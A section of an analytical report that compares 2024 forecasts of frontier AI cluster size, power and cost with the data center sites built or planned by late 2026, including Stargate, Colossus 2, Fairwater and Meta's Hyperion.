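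### How much of the Stargate program exists

In September 2025 the partners said they were on course to secure the full 10 gigawatts and $500 billion by the end of that year, though securing a site takes much less time than building one. Epoch AI's April 2026 survey found seven American sites with a planned total of more than 9 gigawatts of facility power. The table combines that survey with later announcements.

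| Stage in late 2026 | Sites | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Abilene | 1.2 gigawatts, of which 0.9 confirmed |
| Under construction | Shackelford County and Milam County (Texas), New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan, Lordstown (Ohio) | 8.1 to 8.4 gigawatts |
| Announced | a second Ohio site, Georgia | about 13 gigawatts |

Shackelford County and New Mexico account for half of the capacity under construction. Neither had any computing running when Epoch AI last updated its pages on them in July. The first building in Milam County was due in October, but chips still have to be installed after a building is finished. The sites under construction are also at very different stages. In April, Lordstown was mostly a server factory with some cleared land beside it.

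The announced sites would more than double the program, if they count as part of it. In August OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus in Ohio with at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The first 800 megawatts should start in 2028, and construction should continue through 2032, well past the four years originally announced. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts and has reportedly agreed to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI leaves and the owner has to sell at a loss. In July, ServerNews' *OpenAI намерена построить 3,2-ГВт ИИ ЦОД Project Camelia в Джорджии* (2026) reported that OpenAI had contracted for 3.2 gigawatts from the local utility in Georgia.

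About 12 percent of the original 10 gigawatts was running, or 9 percent counting only the confirmed buildings. Abilene's share of the $500 billion is harder to calculate. It is 6 percent at Epoch AI's estimate and 11 percent if the reported $55 billion is right. The program's headline figures work out to $50 billion per gigawatt, which is close to $55 billion for 1.2 gigawatts. At the costs per gigawatt estimated by Epoch AI and Van Nieuwerburgh, all seven sites would cost only about $260 billion to $340 billion. The partners may have based the $500 billion on costs like those reported for Abilene, or included expenses that these estimates leave out.

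Some of the money for the later sites is in place. Oracle's partners had raised $72 billion of debt for data centers in Michigan, Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico, according to The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund*. Of that, $16.3 billion was for the Michigan site. The bond fund manager PIMCO provided about $10 billion of the Michigan financing after American banks pulled back because they doubted that demand for AI computing would last.

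### Were rivals faster and cheaper?

Cleanview concludes that Stargate's sites are taking longer and costing more than those of OpenAI's competitors, and it blames the decision to build private power plants. Its main comparison is with New Carlisle, Amazon's grid-powered site for Anthropic in Indiana. Work began there around the same time as at Abilene, and Cleanview's satellite analysis shows that the site passed a gigawatt in March 2026, with five times Abilene's capacity.

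Epoch AI's estimates largely agree. In late March 2026 New Carlisle had 4.4 times as much IT power as Abilene, and it passed a gigawatt of facility power about seven months earlier. Abilene narrowed the gap after Cleanview's data ended, tripling its IT power by September.

Abilene does not look slow compared with the sites in Epoch AI's survey. Those sites took or were expected to take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Abilene took 16 months from the first land clearing to a working building and about two years and five months to its estimated completion. The third and fourth buildings took 14 months from the start of construction, which was longer than the 12 months scheduled but no slower than the first building.

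The evidence that private power caused the delays at Abilene is weak. Oracle says the campus draws mainly on the grid and that the gas plant will eventually serve as backup. The plant looked complete in satellite images from March 2026, two months before Epoch AI's date for the third and fourth buildings, so something else probably delayed them.

The unfinished sites give mixed evidence about on-site and grid power. In New Mexico, where the developers plan to generate all the power on site, the state blocked a gas pipeline in March. In September, energy delays led Oracle to send the developer a force majeure notice (a formal claim that events beyond a company's control are affecting a contract), according to Wheatley's *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (2026). The Wisconsin site, which depends on the grid, may also miss its planned start in the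 second half of 2027 because regulators have not approved its power connection, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026). Epoch AI expects both sites, along with three others, to be complete in the last quarter of 2028, so its survey does not favor either source of power.

Epoch AI uses the same price per gigawatt for every site, so its figures cannot be used to test the claim about cost. Cleanview relies instead on Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, who told Stanford students that his data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips. Cleanview says a typical building ready for chips costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt.

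Lochmiller was probably talking about IT power, because the joint venture's $15 billion comes to $18.2 billion per gigawatt of IT power, close to his figure, but only $12.5 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Abilene's buildings cost about twice as much as usual if Cleanview's typical range also refers to IT power, or 14 to 39 percent more if it refers to facility power. Part of any premium pays upfront for power plants, which grid customers pay for through their electricity bills. Epoch AI also expects on-site gas and closed-loop cooling to make the Stargate sites more expensive, but it disagrees about speed and thinks they will probably make the sites quicker to build.

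## 2026: Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater near one gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five sites, including Abilene, would reach one gigawatt in 2026. The largest at the time, New Carlisle, had about 400 megawatts of IT power. By early December 2026, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had passed a gigawatt of both IT power and facility power, and Abilene had probably passed a gigawatt of facility power. Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta had not reached a gigawatt on either measure.

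### Five forecast dates

The forecast was for facility power, so the table multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites, by 1.4 for Colossus 2 and by 1.43 for Abilene. It counts delays from the end of the forecast month.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Facility power at the end of that month | Passed 1 GW of facility power | Delay | Passed 1 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
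| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 750 MW | March 23, 2026 | 2 months | October 19, 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 330 MW | by June 15, 2026 | up to 3.5 months | by late November 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 390 MW | not reached (760 MW) | | no known plan |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 440 MW | expected July 2027 | about 13 months | expected July 2028 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 590 MW | November 1, 2026 (unconfirmed) | 3 months | no plan |

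Every site missed its projected date for reaching one gigawatt, and Colossus 2 had only a third of the expected power at the end of its projected month. The exact delays are uncertain because Epoch AI dates the threshold from the first image or document that shows a site above one gigawatt. Colossus 2 went from about 690 to 1,320 megawatts between observations in April and June, so it may have passed one gigawatt some weeks before June 15.

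Epoch AI had called Microsoft's Atlanta site a "borderline" case, and it overestimated both the site's size and the speed of construction. The last two of the four buildings opened in mid-June, and the finished site has 636 megawatts of IT power. Overhead would have to add 57 percent to bring the total to a gigawatt, above Epoch AI's usual range of 20 to 50 percent.

Prometheus is the worst miss, although its date depends on the overhead used in the conversion. Meta rents some of the halls from other companies, whose buildings tend to have more overhead than its own. If overhead were 40 percent across the whole site, Prometheus would pass a gigawatt in January 2027 instead of July.

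Epoch AI's forecast for computing capacity was much more accurate. The group expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. By late November it ranked first, with an estimated 1,475,000.

### What the companies built

Each site's capacity grew in large steps because a building or group of buildings usually starts operating all at once. These are Epoch AI's estimates of IT power in megawatts.

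| End of | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle | Prometheus | Fairwater Atlanta | Fairwater Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0 | 398 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 239 | 626 | 76 | 321 | 0 |
| March 2026 | 239 | 910 | 368 | 321 | 0 |
| June 2026 | 946 | 910 | 368 | 636 | 369 |
| September 2026 | 946 | 910 | 471 | 636 | 369 |
| November 2026 | 1,246 | 1,037 | 676 | 636 | 369 |

The next table shows who owns and uses the chips, with costs at Epoch AI's standard price.

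| Site | Chip owner | Users | Chips | H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,475,000 | $47 billion |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon Trainium2 | 818,000 | $39.3 billion |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | Nvidia B300 | 770,000 | $25.6 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Nvidia B200 | 769,000 | $24.1 billion |
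| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Nvidia B200 | 446,000 | $14.0 billion |

**Colossus 2** was the fastest to reach a gigawatt of facility power, less than 16 months after land clearing began next to an existing building in Memphis at the end of February 2025. New Carlisle took 25 months and Abilene about 29. The figures for Colossus 2 are better supported than most because SpaceX had to describe the site in its stock-market filing. According to Epoch AI, the filing lists a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors, a second of 110,000 GB300s, and a further expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s. Cooling and power equipment visible in June was consistent with all these processors running.

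The $47 billion may be too low. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI reportedly will spend $18B+ more on Nvidia chips* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that xAI would buy 300,000 chips for Colossus 2 for at least $18 billion, or $60,000 per chip, not counting servers and other equipment. Epoch AI's standard price includes about $59,000 per GB300 for the chip, its server and the network together. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price, Colossus 2 would cost about $61 billion.

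**New Carlisle** was the largest site in the world for much of the year before June 2026, and it again led in IT power from October until Colossus 2 overtook it in November. Amazon's own cost figure for the site is far below Epoch AI's estimate of $39.3 billion. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) describes an $11 billion campus of 30 buildings that will eventually draw 2.2 gigawatts. The $11 billion probably covers construction but not chips, since Epoch AI allows about $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works at the site's present size. Epoch AI's total may also be too high, because Amazon designs Trainium2 itself and may pay less per watt than a company that buys from Nvidia.

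The same article calls the campus "fully operational" in October 2025, when seven buildings were running. Epoch AI estimates that 18 were running a year later and expects another 14 in March 2028, which would bring the site to 1,925 megawatts of IT power and a cost of $72.9 billion.

**Prometheus** is spread along a business park in New Albany, Ohio. Meta combined ordinary data center buildings, rented halls and weatherproof tents. ITPro, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that it did this to expand faster. The tents have been slow to start up. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* reports that infrared drone video in August showed heat coming from the roof vents of four tents in a group of six. The tents had been structurally complete since May.

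The November figure of 676 megawatts is a projection Epoch AI made in early October. It assumes that two gas plants started on schedule and that eight more tents came into use with them. The last capacity supported by direct observation is the 471 megawatts of August. Epoch AI has overestimated Prometheus before. In June 2026, it listed Prometheus as the world's largest site, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May. The newer estimate for that date is 419,000, and on the revised figures Prometheus has never been the largest site.

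Zuckerberg promised in 2025 that Prometheus would come online in 2026, the business news site Verdict reported. It did, but its full gigawatt of IT power depends on a third group of tents and another power plant, which Epoch AI does not expect until the middle of 2028.

**Fairwater Atlanta** is in Fayetteville, Georgia. QTS developed it and Microsoft is the tenant, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Microsoft did not disclose the site's cost or electricity consumption when it presented it in November 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so both figures in the tables are outside estimates. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but their tenant is unknown.

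**Fairwater Wisconsin**, in Mount Pleasant, is the larger project, but only one of its buildings is operating. Microsoft announced that building's start on April 16, 2026, within weeks of the March date that Epoch AI had forecast. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the whole site to be running by September 2027 at a cost of more than $100 billion. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives a date of May 2028 and a cost of $85.7 billion, for 2,263 megawatts of IT power and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. A second building like the first should open in February 2027. Microsoft has redesigned the remainder as nine buildings, and in May 2026 contractors were still leveling the ground for them.

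### Musk's promise to double Colossus 2

In early December 2026, Elon Musk posted that the IT power of Colossus 2 would double in about 30 days, according to *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, a brief from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. That would bring it to about 2.5 gigawatts in early January 2027, more than Microsoft plans for the whole Wisconsin site. Epoch AI projects 1.776 gigawatts for Colossus 2 in March 2027.

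No site in the tables has grown nearly this fast. The largest increase at Colossus 2 so far was 456 megawatts in the ten weeks before June 15. Musk's promise requires 1,246 megawatts in 30 days, more than six times that rate. Such a jump is possible if most of the chips are already installed and lack only electricity. Musk had posted a week earlier that a new grid connection would supply almost a gigawatt, but Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) found no confirmation from the Tennessee Valley Authority. The authority's only reported approval for the site's owner was for more than 100 megawatts. Even a full gigawatt would be less than the roughly 1.7 gigawatts of facility power that the extra computing equipment would need.

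Musk has a record of announcing capacity at Colossus 2 before it exists. His company projected that the site would reach one gigawatt 12 months after construction started, and missed that target by up to three and a half months. Early in 2026 he announced that the site had reached a gigawatt, but Epoch AI published a satellite image showing enough cooling for about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The advertised gigawatt was based on 550,000 chips, and by Musk's count Colossus 2 did not have that many running until September.

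That September count came with a new schedule. According to *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, Musk said that 220,000 more GB300 chips would start within days, another 220,000 at the end of November and a last 220,000 by the end of December. Including the chips at Colossus 1, the company would then have 1.44 million, the total Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*.

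On this schedule, Colossus 2 should have had 990,000 chips running by the end of November. Epoch AI's estimate of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents corresponds to about 580,000 chips of the kind installed there, which would include almost none of the promised additions. The estimate may be out of date, since Epoch AI relies on occasional images and documents, but a gap of 400,000 chips is too large for timing alone to explain.

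The December promise looks like most of the September plan with a slightly later date. Two and a half gigawatts would power about 1.1 million chips, compared with the 1.21 million that Musk had scheduled for the end of the year. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reported in November that SpaceXAI was adding two data centers across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, so there is construction behind the promise. Judging by Musk's record, the capacity will probably arrive, but several months late, which would fit Epoch AI's projection better than his.

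### Which chips train models?

A site with a million H100-equivalents is not automatically a training cluster of that size, because some of the chips may be serving customers.

Colossus 2 is the hardest case, because its owner rents out part of it. Anthropic has used the site since June 2026, and Cursor has access through a partnership with SpaceX. Saleem (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs*, reported a $6.3 billion rental deal for Colossus 2 chips that month and questioned what it meant for SpaceXAI's own Grok models. At Epoch AI's estimate of what a typical site costs to own and run, $6.3 billion would cover all of Colossus 2 at its June size for about nine months, so the deal must be for part of the site, for a short time, or both. SpaceXAI would have to keep about two-thirds of the present site to train on a million H100-equivalents there.

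Anthropic is the only user of New Carlisle, but it doesn't use the site only for training. In October 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier, Amazon's group of data centers for Anthropic in three states, and that about half of those chips were in New Carlisle. "Running" a model normally means serving it to users, although the company may have used the word loosely to include training.

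Meta is the only user of Prometheus and can devote all of it to one model. There is no public figure for how Meta divides the site between training and other AI work.

The Fairwater sites best fit the description of training clusters. Epoch AI thinks both probably provide training capacity for OpenAI. However, ETCentric's *Microsoft Introduces New Era of Connected AI Super Clusters*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Microsoft will run its own models at Fairwater as well as train them, and names OpenAI, Mistral and xAI as customers.

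### How Microsoft joins its sites

Microsoft designed the Fairwater sites to work together, which makes them the most important test of whether separate sites can count as one cluster. It chose this design partly because spreading the chips over several regions meant that no single region had to supply all the electricity.

The Fairwater network has three layers. Inside a rack, up to 72 Nvidia chips exchange data at 1.8 terabytes per second each. Between racks on the same site, each chip connects at 800 gigabits per second, one-eighteenth as fast. A private optical network joins Atlanta to Wisconsin and to older Microsoft supercomputers. Converge Digest, a publication on network technology, reports that Microsoft laid more than 120,000 miles of new fiber across the United States in a year to extend it.

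Atlanta and Mount Pleasant are about 670 miles apart in a straight line, so a signal needs at least 11 milliseconds to go there and back. That delay is tolerable if each training step lasts several seconds. The volume of data is a bigger problem. If the two sites combine their results after every step, they have to exchange roughly two terabytes each time for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter.

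Microsoft does not have to split every step in this way. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* explains that the company assigns work to sites according to how much bandwidth each phase of training needs and how much delay it can tolerate. One site might do the tightly coupled part of a run while another generates practice answers for reinforcement learning, where the model improves by having its attempts graded. Generating those answers requires far less communication between sites.

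Both arrangements use two sites to produce one model, but only the first makes them act as one large machine. Microsoft says the linked sites can finish training in weeks instead of several months. This describes what the network can do and does not show that OpenAI or Microsoft has used all the chips at both sites for a single run.

Together, the two Fairwater sites have 1,215,000 H100-equivalents, 1,005 megawatts of IT power and a capital cost of $38.1 billion. They reached that size on June 14, 2026, when the last Atlanta buildings opened. Epoch AI dates Colossus 2's expansion past one million H100-equivalents to the next day.

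Amazon's Project Rainier might be another linked cluster. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* describes a site in Canton, Mississippi, that had 214,000 H100-equivalents in July and probably belongs to the project. Canton and New Carlisle together have just over a million. But a shared project name and customer are weaker evidence of a link than Microsoft's purpose-built network, and Anthropic could be using the two sites for different jobs.

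### Scoring the 2026 row

Under the single-site rule, Colossus 2 is the cluster to compare with Aschenbrenner's 2026 projection. The loose reading counts linked sites as one cluster, and the two Fairwater sites are the clearest example. The strict reading counts only the chips that one developer uses for training at one site.

Nobody outside the companies knows that last number, so the table gives a range. In the *AI 2027* supplement, Dean expected a leading company to use 36 percent of its computing for training, and the low end applies that share to Colossus 2. The high end assumes that OpenAI uses all eight buildings at Abilene for training.

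| | Forecast | Strict: training chips only | Single site: Colossus 2 | Loose: both Fairwater sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1 million | 0.5 to 1.0 million | 1.5 million | 1.2 million |
| Facility power | 1 GW | 0.6 to 1.2 GW | 1.7 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Capital cost | tens of billions | $17 billion to $31 billion | $47 billion | $38 billion |

**Computing capacity** was on schedule for a single site. Aschenbrenner's growth rate gives a million H100-equivalents in August 2026 and about 1.4 million by the end of November. Colossus 2 had 1.1 million in June and 1.5 million in late November, so it was up to two months ahead. Even divided by 1.4, Epoch AI's margin of error for power, the November figure is just over a million.

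On the loose reading, the forecast still came true, and a second cluster had passed the threshold. On the strict reading, it probably failed, though by not much more than a factor of two. It would come true on that reading only if OpenAI used nearly all of Abilene for training and the last two buildings there were running.

Aschenbrenner's power forecast was only slightly low. He allowed 1 kilowatt of facility power per H100-equivalent, and Colossus 2 needed about 1.2 kilowatts in June, when it first exceeded a million H100-equivalents. The 2024 clusters had exceeded his allowance by much more.

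Aschenbrenner's cost forecast is correct on every reading. Colossus 2's cost is about two-thirds of the way up his "tens of billions" range on a logarithmic scale. But the site cost around $32,000 per H100-equivalent in June, more than the $15,000 to $22,000 implied by his assumptions about falling prices. A developer who budgeted from those assumptions would have run out of money with the site roughly half built.

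This accurate prediction is better evidence of forecasting skill than the one for 2024, because work on Colossus 2 did not begin until eight months after Aschenbrenner published his table. The largest site grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 1,475,000 in November 2026, a factor of about 3.3 a year, compared with the 3.2 he had assumed.

The more cautious projection that Pilz and colleagues made in April 2025 was too low. Colossus 2 has about twice the computing capacity the projection implied for December 2026, and its hardware is worth about $32 billion at Epoch AI's price, compared with $19 billion in the projection. Even the linked Fairwater sites are well above the projection, and the largest cluster is near it only under the strict reading.

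## Hyperion and the sites due in 2027 and 2028: is a $100 billion cluster on schedule?

The next threshold in the 2024 predictions, after one gigawatt, is a $100 billion cluster. Amodei expected companies to build such clusters by 2027, Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning one for 2028, and Aschenbrenner projected a cost in the hundreds of billions for 2028. The largest site of late 2026, Colossus 2, would cost about $47 billion at Epoch AI's price. For now, these predictions can only be tested against sites that companies are still building or planning.

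### What $100 billion buys

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that price, $100 billion buys 2.6 gigawatts, a little over twice the present size of Colossus 2. At Van Nieuwerburgh's higher price, it buys 2.0 gigawatts.

The computing power that $100 billion buys depends on when the developer buys the chips. At Abilene's cost per H100-equivalent, it would buy about 3.3 million of them. Epoch AI's estimates for Hyperion and two Stargate sites due in 2028 imply between 6.7 and 7.7 million for the same money, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

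With the chips expected in 2028, a growing site would reach the three figures in Aschenbrenner's 2028 row at different times, passing $100 billion first, then 10 million H100-equivalents, and 10 gigawatts much later. Ten million H100-equivalents would need only 3.4 to 3.9 gigawatts of IT power and cost $130 billion to $150 billion. Reaching 10 gigawatts of facility power would take a site about twice that size.

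### Hyperion's growing price

Meta is building Hyperion in Richland Parish, in rural northeast Louisiana. The project was first announced in December 2024 as a $10 billion data center with 4 million square feet of buildings on 2,250 acres, according to *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*, a release from the state agency Louisiana Economic Development. Meta expected construction to continue through 2030. Tom's Hardware reported a planned capacity of more than 2 gigawatts.

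The plan grew several times. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that the site would eventually reach 5 gigawatts. A month later, President Trump told his cabinet that Meta would spend $50 billion there, according to Fortune (2026). Meta then quietly acquired another 1,400 acres. *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the company agreed to pay for seven gas-fired plants in addition to three that regulators had already approved. The expansion became official in July, and Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes nearly 10 million square feet and 5 gigawatts of IT capacity.

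| Date | Planned capacity | Announced sum | Sum per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | more than 2 gigawatts | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| October 2025 | about 2 gigawatts | $27 billion | $13 billion |
| July 2026 | 5 gigawatts | more than $50 billion | $10 billion |

None of these sums could cover the chips, since Epoch AI estimates $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power for servers and networking alone. Meta's planned spending on other sites follows the same pattern. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026) reports that figure for a one-gigawatt site in Lebanon, Indiana, and Bloomberg's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026) reports the same for a gigawatt-sized site in Texas.

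With chips included, 5 gigawatts of IT power would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt and $245 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* gives a projected cost of more than $200 billion, which is consistent with these estimates. The finished campus would therefore cost about twice as much as a $100 billion cluster, and about four times the announced $50 billion.

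### Outside money for the buildings

In October 2025, Meta formed a joint venture to own the Hyperion campus, in which funds managed by Blue Owl Capital hold 80 percent and Meta holds 20 percent. According to Meta (2025), the partners agreed to pay $27 billion for the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. The Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received about $3 billion back for what it had already put in.

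Most of the money is borrowed. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) reported more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity. Fortune (2025) called it the largest private debt offering ever and said its A+ credit rating reflected Meta's backing.

Meta will rent the finished buildings on leases with an initial term of four years, compared with 15 years for Oracle's lease at Abilene. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may owe the joint venture a capped payment based on the campus's value at that time. Consumer and environmental groups asked Louisiana's regulators to investigate whether this arrangement left other electricity customers exposed, but the regulators declined, according to *Meta’s AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion* (Lake, 2026).

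The $27 billion also provides a rare check on Epoch AI's standard price. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* puts the first phase at 1,632 megawatts of IT power and $61.8 billion, of which about $20 billion would be for everything except computing hardware. If the joint venture's $27 billion budget covers the same phase, the non-hardware cost is about a third higher than Epoch AI's figure and close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for buildings and power. The whole phase would then cost about $69 billion.

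### Construction and power

Workers began clearing land in December 2024 and were laying foundations by October 2025. In April 2026, two buildings had finished roofs and much of their cooling equipment, and two more were partly built. Epoch AI expects the first phase, with 4.1 million H100-equivalents, to be running around January 1, 2028.

The date comes from a Meta blog post, and Epoch AI shows the entire phase opening at once. The gigawatt sites of 2026 opened in stages, so some of Hyperion's chips could start in 2027, and the last may start well after January 2028. The business news site Quartz, citing IEEE Spectrum, reported that the first 2 gigawatts would be complete by 2030, the year given in Meta's original announcement.

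The first phase, at least, has a source of power. Epoch AI expected a 1.8-gigawatt grid connection to be ready by December 1, 2026, and the three approved gas plants have a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts.

The seven additional plants would bring the total to 7.5 gigawatts, but they still need approval from the Louisiana Public Service Commission, which plans to vote on December 16. Local groups want a judge to stop the vote because, they say, the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). One plant already under construction is over its original budget (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*).

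Only Hyperion's first phase counts as under construction. Epoch AI wrote in September that it had found no concrete evidence that Meta would build all 5 gigawatts at this one site. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, Hyperion needs about one more gigawatt of IT power after the first phase to pass $100 billion, so whether it does so before other sites depends heavily on the new gas plants.

### The other candidates

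The table uses Epoch AI's price. The power and cost figures for the two Google sites are converted from projected H100-equivalents, using the power that Google's recent TPU v7 chips need at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site. The figures for Ohio and Colossus 3 are based on the assumption that the announced gigawatts are facility power with 40 percent overhead.

| Site | Status | Main capacity due | H100-equivalents | IT power | Capital cost |
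|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Goodnight | under construction | October 2027 | 2.0 million | about 1.4 GW | about $55 billion |
| Hyperion, first phase | under construction | January 2028 | 4.1 million | 1.6 GW | $62 billion |
| Google Fort Wayne | under construction | April 2028 | 1.4 million | about 1.0 GW | about $38 billion |
| Stargate Shackelford | under construction | November 2028 | 3.6 million | 1.4 GW | $53 billion |
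| Stargate New Mexico | under construction | December 2028 | 5.1 million | 1.75 GW | $66 billion |
| Hyperion, full campus | announced, power not approved | no firm date | | 5.0 GW | $190 billion |
| OpenAI's Ohio campus | announced, lease signed | 2032 | | about 7 GW | about $270 billion |
| Colossus 3, Arizona | announced, not permitted | no firm date | | about 4.3 GW | about $160 billion |

**Shackelford** is a campus of ten 140-megawatt buildings, 20 kilometers from Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that the first building will open in August 2027 and that the eighth will bring the site above a gigawatt of IT power in October 2028. These dates are six months after the completion dates in state building filings, to allow time to install and test equipment. Epoch AI earlier projected that the first building would open in January 2027.

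**New Mexico** should have the most computing capacity of any site now under construction, but its completion date is uncertain. Satellite images from June 2026 showed structural work on the main buildings but no completed roofs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. A stormwater permit lists completion at the end of 2027, and Epoch AI added a year to be cautious. It made that estimate in July, before energy delays led Oracle to send its force majeure notice. The developers plan to power the site with up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, and few projects have used fuel cells on that scale.

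**Google** is spreading new capacity across many sites. The largest in Epoch AI's projections, Goodnight and Fort Wayne, would each cost far less than $100 billion. Google would have to link several sites to build a cluster that expensive.

Projections for 2027 can change quickly, as they did for another site, at Cedar Rapids, Iowa. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the developer QTS to have 990,000 H100-equivalents running there by mid-November and 3.5 million a year later, which would have made it the world's largest. In October, Epoch AI cut the final size to 2.25 million and tentatively named Meta as the user. In late November the site was not among the top five, even though the fifth-largest had only 769,000. The largest foreign project in the June projections, Stargate's site in the United Arab Emirates, was due to reach 2 million in January 2028.

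OpenAI's Ohio campus is the largest plan with a signed lease. SoftBank subsidiary SB Energy is developing it at a former uranium processing plant and intends to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines, according to Deutscher. If the campus grew steadily from its first 800 megawatts in 2028 until 2032, its cost would pass $100 billion around the end of 2029.

**Colossus 3** is SpaceX's proposal for Cochise County, Arizona. The company has asked for up to 6 gigawatts, and local news put the cost at $50 billion, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). As at Hyperion, that sum is far too small to include the chips. The county's planning commission is due to vote on December 9, but Arizona's attorney general has asked for a delay. SpaceX brought Colossus 2 to its present size about 21 months after it began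 clearing land. At the same average pace, Colossus 3 would pass $100 billion in late 2030 if work started in January 2027. SpaceX would have to build almost twice as fast to reach $100 billion by the end of 2028.

### When could a site pass $100 billion?

Colossus 2 has the best chance of being the first to reach $100 billion, because it already has 1,246 megawatts. If Musk doubles that capacity as promised, the site would be worth about $94 billion at Epoch AI's price and $122 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's. If the added capacity arrives during 2027, even months late, Amodei's forecast would be right or nearly right. Epoch AI's projection is more cautious, with capacity worth only about $67 billion at the site in March 2027.

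Fairwater Wisconsin is next, with a plan for May 2028 that would cost $85.7 billion, or $111 billion at the higher price. It also looks a lot like the machine in the 2024 leak, since Microsoft is building it and OpenAI will probably use it, so the leaked machine may end up being built under a different name.

At Epoch AI's price, no single site has a dated construction plan that reaches $100 billion by the end of 2028. Linked sites could reach that figure sooner, since Fairwater Wisconsin and Fairwater Atlanta together would cost about $110 billion in May 2028. Abilene and Shackelford also have the same chip owner and user and are only 20 kilometers apart, but together they would cost $84 billion in November 2028.

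The growth of past sites suggests a slightly earlier date. The IT power of the largest site rose from 237 megawatts (Google's Papillion) in August 2024 to 1,246 megawatts in late November 2026, doubling about once a year. Another doubling would bring it close to 2.6 gigawatts at the end of 2027. Most sites due in 2026 were late, so 2028 seems the most likely year for the first $100 billion cluster, about a year later than Amodei expected. If he meant only that companies would aim to build one, he was right by 2026.

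### Interim score for 2028

The next table compares Aschenbrenner's 2028 row with the highest figure projected for any single site by the end of that year.

| | 2028 row | Projected leader | Share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 10 million | 5.1 million (New Mexico) | about half |
| Facility power | 10 GW | 2.7 GW (Fairwater Wisconsin) | about a quarter |
| Capital cost | hundreds of billions | $86 billion to $111 billion (Fairwater Wisconsin) | near the bottom of the range |

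Computing capacity would gradually fall behind Aschenbrenner's growth path. Hyperion's first phase would be only about two months behind if it opens on time in January 2028, and New Mexico's 5.1 million in December would be about 11 months behind.

Cost is closer to his forecast than the label suggests. His assumptions about falling prices put the 2028 cluster at $83 billion to $150 billion, and Fairwater Wisconsin is within that range at either price. Power is far below his forecast because he assumed a fixed amount of power per H100-equivalent.

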